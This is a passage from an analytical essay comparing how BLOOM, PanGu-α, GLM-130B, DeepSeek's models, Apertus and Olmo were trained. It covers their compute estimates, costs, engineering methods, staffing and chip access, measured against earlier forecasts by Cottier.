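This is nearly a quarter more than GPT-3's training compute. Averaged over all 1.08 million chip-hours, it equals about 32 per cent of the A100's peak speed. BigScience reported 50 per cent, but that was for its fastest configuration. The same calculation for Meta's 63-day run gives only about 19 per cent, because Meta's chips spent so much time idle or repeating lost work. The gap does not prove that BigScience had better engineers, since Meta had the harder job of keeping 992 chips running and trained in FP16. But BigScience clearly had the skill to use its chips well.

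### Where the engineers came from

More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for BigScience, and hundreds of them contributed directly to its releases. They included linguists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. The project had 30 working groups, each with chairs who organised its work, and encouraged people to join more than one.

Very few of the people involved in BLOOM kept the training going. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who seems to have contributed most to the model's development, told Cottier that a few dozen people had worked in the modelling group but only "probably three" in the engineering group. Cottier had found that the other teams behind GPT-3-like models had at least ten people and worked in AI labs. He thought BigScience had got round this by crowd-sourcing its talent. The project was open to almost anyone, and the best contributors became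 prominent. An open project can find good people this way because volunteers show what they can do before anyone relies on them. Stella Biderman, the second-largest contributor to EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, became one of BLOOM's major contributors.

However, crowd-sourcing explains less of the engineering than Cottier suggested. Bekman was a Hugging Face employee. Hugging Face named six outsiders as the engineering foundation of the project, including Samyam Rajbhandari and Jeff Rasley, who had helped create ZeRO at Microsoft, and Deepak Narayanan, who had led NVIDIA's paper on combining forms of parallelism. Microsoft's developers spent many weeks on the project's needs, and NVIDIA's answered the team's questions. Staff at the supercomputing centre gave technical support, and the PyTorch team fixed bugs.

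BigScience therefore had help from the people who developed its training software, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Another group that downloaded the same code could not count on that help. Open recruitment probably mattered more for the dataset, which combined 498 smaller collections and needed people who could read dozens of languages.

### Why BLOOM fell short of GPT-3

In *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, another post in his series, Cottier estimated that BLOOM's accuracy was about 2 percentage points below GPT-3's (90% CI: 1–10 points). He inferred this from BLOOM's similarity to OPT-175B. Each model averaged about 47 per cent on the tasks for which BigScience had tested both. Meta had found OPT-175B about 2 points behind GPT-3 on a different set of tasks, so Cottier assumed the same gap for BLOOM. He warned that the shared tasks were far from comprehensive. His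 later view that OPT-175B was much weaker than GPT-3 also suggests that BLOOM was more than 2 points behind.

The multilingual training data is the most likely cause of BLOOM's weaker results compared with GPT-3. English made up about 30 per cent of BLOOM's training data, or roughly 110 billion tokens, compared with 93 per cent of GPT-3's, or roughly 280 billion. Most of the tests used to compare the two models are in English.

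A shortage of tokens overall cannot explain the gap, since BLOOM was trained on more tokens than GPT-3 and was almost exactly the same size. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for BLOOM and 2.00 for GPT-3. If only the English text counted, BLOOM's predicted loss would rise to 2.08. The right figure for BLOOM is probably between 1.99 and 2.08, because a model can carry over some of what it learns from one language to another.

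BLOOM was trained on too few tokens for its size, as was GPT-3. The Chinchilla scaling laws came out while BLOOM was training. At 20 tokens per parameter, BigScience could have used the same compute to train a 57-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.95. But its dataset held only 341 billion tokens. BigScience responded by training on 25 billion of them a second time.

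Inexperience may also have hurt BLOOM's performance. During the failed trial, the team found that an extra normalisation layer, which rescales the model's inputs, made training more stable, but tests on smaller models showed that it also made them worse at tasks they had not seen examples of. BigScience kept the layer in BLOOM as a precaution and later acknowledged that BF16 might have made it unnecessary. A team that had already trained a model of this size in BF16 might have known whether the layer was needed. Still, Meta's more experienced team got about the same average score with mostly English text, so inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason for BLOOM's results.

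### PanGu-α: more chips, less training

Huawei developed PanGu-α with Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University and the company Recurrent AI. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 207 billion parameters, which the team believed was the largest Chinese language model at the time. They trained it using Huawei's own Ascend 910 chips and MindSpore software, and started with 2,048 chips, more than five times as many as BLOOM used.

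The engineering was advanced for its time. The team cut the model's 64 layers into a 16-stage pipeline, split each layer over eight chips and ran 16 copies of this arrangement, using 2,048 chips in all. Huawei evidently did not need Megatron-LM to train across thousands of chips. Its method was much the same as the one NVIDIA published for its own chips in April 2021, the month the PanGu-α paper came out.

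The team also had to build its own dataset, because the largest Chinese collections it knew of held only about 300 gigabytes. It filtered 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes. The standard method of removing near-duplicates took more than eight hours to process 200 megabytes, so the team wrote a new one that processed 500 gigabytes in three and a half hours.

The finished corpus held about 258 billion tokens, but the largest model saw only about 40 billion, a figure that Cottier took from the training curve in the paper. This gives

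6 × 207 billion parameters × 40 billion tokens ≈ 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP

or 16 per cent of GPT-3's training compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 100% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 123% |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | about 40 billion | 0.2 | 16% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 | 18% |

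EleutherAI's volunteers, using 96 donated chips, trained their model with slightly more compute than Huawei's partnership used for PanGu-α, which was ten times the size. By the Chinchilla rule, PanGu-α's compute would have suited a model of about 20 billion parameters.

The token count is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues also list how many times training passed through each source of text, and multiplying those figures out gives about 318 billion tokens, which would put PanGu-α above GPT-3 in compute. But the list is inconsistent with the sampling shares beside it. The figures for e-books imply a total of 104 billion tokens, while those for public datasets imply 920 billion. The figure of 40 billion is more credible, especially as the team described the model as "still under-trained". The loss was still falling when training stopped at 2.49, not far below the 2.58 of a version with 13 billion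 parameters.

### Time, money or a fault

Cottier thought the team might have stopped so early because it ran out of time, ran out of money, or met a technical problem that it could not fix before a deadline. He had no evidence favoring any of these reasons and gave them roughly equal weight. He still listed PanGu-α among his evidence that access to compute was the main barrier, although his weights imply only about a one-in-three chance that the team stopped because it lacked money for computing.

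According to the paper, the team halved the number of chips to 1,024 partway through the run and used the rest for other experiments. It therefore had the hardware to train PanGu-α for longer. This suggests that the cluster was in demand, but not that the team lacked access to chips.

The dates make a shortage of time plausible. The corpus includes web pages collected up to December 2020, so training must have ended later than Cottier's estimate of around October 2020. The team published the paper in April 2021, which left at most about four months to finish the data, train the model and write up the results. If each Ascend chip had run only as fast as OpenAI's V100s did in practice, 2,048 of them would have needed 11 days for PanGu-α's 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP and 68 days to match GPT-3's training compute. The longer run would have been possible, but it would have occupied the whole cluster for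 most of the available time.

A technical fault is harder to rule out. The loss fell steadily, which suggests that the run did not diverge as BigScience's trial did, but frequent hardware failures or slow software would not show up in the loss. Both are plausible on a new chip, and either would mean that engineering was the barrier.

### GLM-130B and other uses of sponsored compute

Peng Cheng Laboratory also provided computing support for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter Chinese model that Baidu announced in December 2021. Cottier thought the model was probably about as capable in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, though he based this on rough evidence of how much compute it took. If he was right, the laboratory's support could help a company reach GPT-3's level, and PanGu-α's weakness had more to do with that project.

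Cottier found no government laboratory that had built a GPT-3-like model by itself. He suspected that governments would struggle to hire the engineers because companies offer better pay, more prestige and less bureaucracy, and that this was partly why states preferred to fund existing teams. In late 2022 he estimated a 10 per cent chance that, within five years, a Western state agency would give an academic group $10 million or more to train a large language model. Later open models such as Apertus and OLMo also used public or donated compute.

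The strongest result of this kind in 2022 was GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University trained with computing time from Zhipu, a Beijing start-up later renamed Z.ai. Zhipu offered its support on 26 April 2022, and the team began training ten days later on 96 servers with eight A100s each, twice as many chips as BLOOM used. Zhipu also sent people to help test the model.

GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by about nine percentage points on BIG-bench-lite, a varied set of language tasks, and by smaller margins on MMLU and LAMBADA. Even if its developers picked favourable tests, as Cottier suspected, it was probably better than BLOOM in English. GLM-130B was trained on only two human languages and BLOOM on 46, which fits the view that covering so many languages lowered BLOOM's English scores. GLM-130B also shows that a university team could train a model of this size once a sponsor supplied the chips.

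## DeepSeek: engineering skill under a limit on chips

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, got its first chips from a hedge fund, whereas Tsinghua University borrowed chips from a start-up. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier built the fund, High-Flyer, which uses machine learning to trade. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China. It spun off DeepSeek in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors saw no business model.

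DeepSeek trained its best-known models on the H800, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with the first US export rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the standard H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek used the H800 to train V3, a model with 671 billion parameters released in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best models then available.

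### What the $5.6 million covers

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for the final run and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
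| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek stated that its reported cost total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of gathering data.

The figure is plausible as far as it goes. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token, so its training compute was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

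or about ten times GPT-3's. Each chip therefore performed about 343 trillion operations a second, 35 per cent of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta's engineers reached much the same share with OPT-175B, so the figure does not depend on chips that DeepSeek kept quiet about.

Patel and colleagues objected that the final run is only a small part of what the model cost. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were apparently H20s, a much slower version made for China. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at $944 million.

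That total is no better a measure of V3's cost, because the same chips also served traders, customers and other research. Cottier's cost model, which multiplies the cost of the final run by two to five, gives an intermediate estimate of $11 million to $28 million for V3's computing.

The number of chips is also in doubt. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, describes minutes of a 2026 meeting between Liang and investors, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips, and most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. An H20 has roughly 15 per cent of an H100's speed, so Patel's 50,000 mixed chips would equal about 25,000 H100s. But by Patel's estimate, DeepSeek should have had most of its chips since early 2025, which conflicts with the minutes.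 Patel and colleagues may have estimated too high, or Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips. He was also asking for money to buy compute, which gave him a reason to stress how little he had.

### Four ways to save

The largest saving came from V3's sparse design, known as a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 expert networks, and each token passes through eight of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much computation per token, but this overstates the saving because such a model would probably also be better. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024, is a fairer comparison. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times V3's training compute. V3 still scored higher on most of DeepSeek's tests, but it was five months newer, so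 better data and training methods may explain part of the difference.

A sparse model wastes chips if too many tokens go to the same few experts. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the software picks. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

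Another technique compresses the model's attention memory. When a model generates an answer, it stores data called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. DeepSeek's models instead store one short vector per token in each layer and reconstruct the keys and values from it. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in memory at about 93 per cent. Compression makes answers cheaper to generate but does little to reduce the $5.6 million training cost. It became more useful for DeepSeek's later reasoning models, which generate huge numbers of answers during training.

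DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplications with one-byte numbers, instead of the two-byte numbers BigScience had used to train BLOOM. In theory, this doubles the speed of the multiplications. One byte covers a narrow range of values, so the software has to scale each set of numbers until the largest fits, and a single outlier can shrink the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the activations in groups of 128 and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

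The H800 also added up the products too imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in one test. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues noted that leading American labs had already used 8-bit training for some time.

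The remaining saving dealt directly with the H800's weakness. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers, so tokens had to travel between servers in almost every layer, and moving them took about as long as the computation. If the chips had waited for each transfer, they would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs one portion of text moving forward through the model with another moving backward, so the chips can compute for one while exchanging data for the other.

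DualPipe also feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, so fewer chips wait at the start and finish. By DeepSeek's formulas, DualPipe has less than a third of the standard schedule's idle time with V3's 16 pipeline stages, assuming a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. DeepSeek's engineers wrote parts of their training software in code close to machine instructions. They reserved 20 of the processors on each chip for communication and sent each token to no more than four servers.

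The run wasted little compute on accidents. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, whereas Meta's team did so repeatedly with OPT-175B.

### Who did the work

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 staff in January 2025, far fewer than a leading lab but many more than the 11 people in Meta's core team for OPT-175B.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they found, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

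In June 2026 the two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. It covers seven papers and their 356 authors. The share with entirely Chinese careers had barely changed, at 53.5 per cent of those with known affiliations. Of the 31 people credited on every paper, only ten had such careers.

Zegart and Johnston also argue that the staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. In 2025 the core 31 had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people listed on a safety document for OpenAI's o1 model, but the median for all DeepSeek authors was only 249. The data is also probably flawed. The average author had 61 publications, which is surprising if, as Liang said, the staff were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, and some authors are listed at American medical institutions, including a children's hospital. The database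 may have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The main finding is still credible, since Liang said that everyone who worked on V2, the model before V3, was local.

Liang made that remark in a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He also said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But he thought a lack of know-how made the shortage worse. He estimated that Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, for a total of up to four times as much.

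Money mattered more by 2026. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) that May, including 20 billion from Liang himself. According to the minutes, he told investors that the largest models elsewhere used about 800 billion parameters per token, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all the new money on compute. With 33 trillion tokens, the final run alone would take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and cost only about $260 million at V3's speed and price. Liang was presumably also counting the purchase of a cluster, the experiments beforehand and perhaps far more data.

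Data had also become harder to get since the period Cottier studied, when developers could gather most of what they needed from the public web. In an unconfirmed transcript of the same meeting, partly translated by the newsletter The Low Down, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, such as examples of expert work for post-training. He first blames the cost, which is no lower in China than in America, but later says that the real limit is time.

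### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, against 12 per cent for GPT-4o. The company said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more training and with longer reasoning. It did not publish the method, and it hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead.

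DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November and released the finished one, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same contest, and the then-current version of o1 scored 79.2. Patel and colleagues agreed that R1 matched o1 in reasoning, though they considered it worse on many other measures. They thought DeepSeek had caught up so quickly because the approach was new and still offered large gains for little compute.

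DeepSeek did publish its method. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and software scores them, for example by checking the final result of a sum. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to this formula:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Many earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. DeepSeek's method doesn't need that model, which saves memory.

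DeepSeek had described the formula in February 2024, seven months before o1. It was already working on the problem, so it is hard to credit o1 with the whole result. The o1 announcement may mainly have shown a capable team that an approach it already knew was worth more effort, as with GPT-3 and DeepMind.

The January paper gave no figure for R1's compute. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek wanted to hide how many chips it had. When *Nature* published a revised version in September 2025, DeepSeek reported 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Because R1 started from V3, this adds about 5 per cent to V3's bill.

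R1 became famous within days, and DeepSeek soon had more daily traffic than Claude or Gemini. R1's quality alone does not explain the excitement. A month earlier, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model that did better than R1 on the few benchmarks Google reported, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Patel and colleagues suggested that R1 attracted more attention partly because nobody expected such a model from China.

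### Small copies of R1

Because DeepSeek had published its recipe and R1 had drawn worldwide attention, others soon imitated it. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the method on a number puzzle in a project called TinyZero. They trained a free model with 3 billion parameters, which learned to check its answers and try alternatives. The computing cost less than $30. A model with half a billion parameters only guessed an answer and stopped, so the method needed a base model that was already capable enough.

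Michael Luo, Sijun Tan and colleagues, also at Berkeley, spent about $4,500 on DeepScaleR in February 2025. They used 3,800 A100 hours of reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. The model's score on the mathematics contest rose from 28.8 to 43.1 per cent, slightly above the 40 per cent scored by o1's first public version.

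These prices leave out even more than DeepSeek's did. Both teams began with free models whose developers had already paid for pretraining, and both tested a narrow range of skills. Neither reproduced R1 at full size. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released.

A copier could also skip reinforcement learning. DeepSeek turned smaller models into reasoning models by training them on about 800,000 sample answers, and anyone with access to R1 could generate a similar set. Patel and colleagues believed some of DeepSeek's own data had come from OpenAI's models.

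### Did the leading labs publish less?

In 2022 Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the leading labs would publish less about their models, and the labs he had in mind did. OpenAI gave no parameter count, training compute or description of the data when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and it withheld the training method for o1. Epoch AI's model database has no training compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI marks its entry for GPT-5 as speculative and its entry for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 as confident.

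OpenAI released the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, after R1 had shown how much attention an open model could attract, though the timing alone does not prove a connection.

The secrecy slowed other developers less than Cottier's study would suggest. DeepSeek needed only four months to match much of o1, and it then published the details in its own paper. One capable developer that publishes its work can undo much of what several others gain from secrecy. Liang had business reasons to publish. In the 2024 interview he said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and earned respect for it, and that its real advantage was a team that knew how to innovate.

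### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two sizes of the model, which can be compared with V3 using the formula for training compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
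| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, although it had used less compute than the original V3. V4-Pro also processes long texts more efficiently than V3.2. With a million tokens of input, it needs 27 per cent as much computation for each new token and 10 per cent as much attention memory.

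DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. But according to the minutes, Liang told his investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind. He may have been thinking of abilities that public tests measure badly, or of models that American labs had not yet released.

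It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a Reuters report that some of the training ran on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei did not specify which stage. Pretraining takes most of the compute, so if DeepSeek used Ascend chips only for post-training, they did a small share of the work. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, apparently V4.

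Other evidence also suggests that post-training is easier. In June 2026, James reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026) that a Huawei-led team had further trained V4-Pro with 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026) covered the same project in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* and noted that Chinese chips worked well for running models but still had difficulty with training.

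DeepSeek's engineers have since worked on Huawei's software. In September 2026 the company released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes this as an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek cannot buy elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful. The arrangement is similar to EleutherAI's with CoreWeave, but much larger.

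ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which discusses the leaked minutes, says Huawei had allotted 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. Liang reportedly compared them to about 4,000 of NVIDIA's newer B-series chips. He also reportedly said DeepSeek needed Huawei less than its larger rivals did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are genuine, the export rules limited DeepSeek's chip supply without cutting it off.

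DeepSeek may put Huawei's chips to a harder test by training its V5 model on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a November report in a Chinese newspaper, which was based on industry sources. In December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That code runs a finished model, so it provides little evidence about whether Huawei's chips can pretrain V5.

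### Replacing compute or multiplying it

DeepSeek's record is good evidence that a developer trying to match an existing model can substitute skill for compute. V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and did better on most of DeepSeek's tests, and V4-Flash improved on V3.2 despite being smaller. A less skilled team with the same 2,048 chips would probably have produced a much weaker model.

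Keeping up with the leading labs is harder, because they can use the same methods on more chips. If a new technique gives DeepSeek four times as much useful training from each chip, a rival with 20 times as many chips has only a fivefold advantage until it adopts the technique too. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

Liang seems to have taken this second view by 2026. According to the minutes, he said that DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to those of the leading American labs with about a twentieth of their computing power, yet he blamed the remaining gap on a lack of compute. These statements are compatible because, under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a twentyfold cut in compute raises the loss by only 16 per cent. A lab with few chips can therefore stay fairly close to the leaders and still need many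 more chips to catch up. The exponent comes from dense models from 2020, so the calculation is only a rough guide to DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek has also used its savings to build larger models. V4-Pro took about three times as much training compute as V3, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the smaller Flash model as a starting point for further scaling.

DeepSeek is short of chips even though its answers are cheap to produce. On 15 November 2026 it began to limit its free chat service. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an article on how Chinese labs are trying to grow with too little compute, quotes the notices. DeepSeek told users that, because it lacked computing power, they could not continue long conversations after 72 hours of inactivity, and the model would read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file.

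## Apertus and OLMo: universities and a nonprofit with public or donated compute

DeepSeek started with a hedge fund's money and chips. University groups rarely have either, and in 2022 Cottier found no GPT-3-like model that academics had built by themselves. By the end of 2025, two Swiss universities had trained Apertus with about 20 times GPT-3's compute, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, had trained Olmo 3 with nearly four times GPT-3's compute.

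### The compute divide

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable machine-learning models and classed a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs' share of large-scale models fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2022, industry teams alone built about 81 per cent of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared that year, 16 came from industry alone and one from academia alone.

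There was a similar gap in everyday research. In papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with members in industry reported using hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did.

Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the divide partly to money and partly to the free or cheap data-centre time that large technology firms give their own researchers. They also cited a lack of engineers, since running a big cluster takes dedicated staff and doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams. They added that academics study a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute. The falling share therefore overstates how many academics wanted to train large models and could not.

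They recommended that governments provide computing power for work that companies neglect, including open models for languages with little online text. Apertus closely fits this description.

### Apertus on a public supercomputer

ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two dense models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both learned from about 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English. For the larger model, the formula for training compute gives

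6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's own, more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24. Either figure is at least 20 times GPT-3's training compute and about twice DeepSeek-V3's.

CSCS granted the project computing time on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips. Training the larger model took several months on 2,048 to 4,096 of them and used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures, downtime and early problems with speed. At the best speed the team reported, 4,096 chips would finish the run in 59 days. The team thought 90 days more realistic, which allows about a third of the time for interruptions and other overheads.

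The paper lists a core team of 17, all at the two universities, and about 70 other contributors, 13 of whom worked at the supercomputing centre, CSCS. The centre therefore supplied dedicated engineers, whom universities usually lack, as well as the chips.

Early Apertus runs varied widely in speed, mainly because the file storage was too slow and a fault in NVIDIA's driver kept interrupting some processor cores. Engineers moved the data to flash storage and turned off the faulty driver feature. A Linux bug also crashed servers until the engineers patched it. The GH200 chip combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, and the operating system sometimes took GPU memory that the model needed. CSCS added a check that at least 90 per cent of a server's GPU memory was free before the server could join a run.

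The training went smoothly. The loss never spiked badly, and the team went back to a checkpoint only once because of an invalid loss value, probably caused by broken hardware. Meta's engineers had a much harder time with OPT-175B, which they trained on a quarter as many chips.

Late in training, the team tried to speed up the run by switching to one-byte numbers, which DeepSeek had used for most of V3's matrix multiplications. Training ran about 26 per cent faster, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, and the team returned to two-byte numbers. DeepSeek had published its method in December 2024, but the description was not enough to make the technique work in a different model. The comparison is imperfect, because the Swiss team changed formats partway through a run, while DeepSeek designed V3's training around the smaller format.

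### More compute than V3, but weaker results

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished assistant with other developers' models. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Meta released its model nine months before Apertus, and Alibaba released Qwen3 four months before Apertus.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B (Ai2) | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
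| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.6 |
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 69.2 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 73.6 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 65.6 |

Apertus did worse than Llama even on questions about Switzerland. But it had some clear strengths. For example, it beat Llama at translating between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language.

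The team pointed out that most rival models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and coding, and that Apertus had not. This explains only part of the gap. Before any post-training, Apertus 70B scored 65.2 per cent on MMLU, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with a tenth as many parameters scored 71.9 per cent.

Covering so many languages probably hurt Apertus less than it had hurt BLOOM. BLOOM was trained on only about 110 billion tokens of English, while Apertus was trained on about 9 trillion tokens of English, code and mathematics, more than Ai2 used to train all of Olmo 3. Apertus also scored below Llama and Qwen on the multilingual knowledge test, where its wide coverage should have helped.

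### What Olmo 3 cost

Ai2, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2014, also publishes its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Its Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives no single price for the larger one, and cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of the kind of figure it avoids. It instead reports the elapsed time, which was about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model.

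*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the cost of Olmo 3.1, an improved version of Olmo 3, at about $2.75 million. It lists 6.1 trillion tokens and 1.376 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. Those chip-hours are exactly what 1,024 chips would supply in 56 days, but those 56 days produced Olmo 3. Ai2 then made Olmo 3.1 by running reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about 113,000 chip-hours and brings the cost to nearly $3 million.

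The formula for training compute gives

6 × 32 billion × 6.1 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

or 3.7 times GPT-3's total. At the same cost per operation, a run of GPT-3's size would cost about $740,000.

Ai2 (2026) reported in March that Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces some attention layers with layers that need less compute, reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, free software for training large sparse models. The Apertus team had considered a sparse design but thought it too risky for its first run.

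### The $152 million award

In August 2025, Ai2 (2025) announced $152 million in support, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, and $77 million from NVIDIA. The two contributions are different kinds of support. NVIDIA's consists of technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, so its value depends on how NVIDIA prices its own products. NVIDIA also gains from having scientists build on its chips, much as Google did when it lent TPUs to researchers.

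The five-year award comes from an NSF programme for research infrastructure. NSF says the award's purpose is to produce a set of fully open models for American scientists. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that a cluster of NVIDIA's B300 chips had begun operating in May 2026. It also credited the project with Olmo Hybrid and with models that analyse video and point to objects in images. Olmo 3 came out before the new cluster was running, so Ai2 must have trained it on other machines.

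Ai2 leads the work with researchers at four universities. Noah Smith, who is in charge, works at both Ai2 and the University of Washington.

### Did Cottier's forecast come true?

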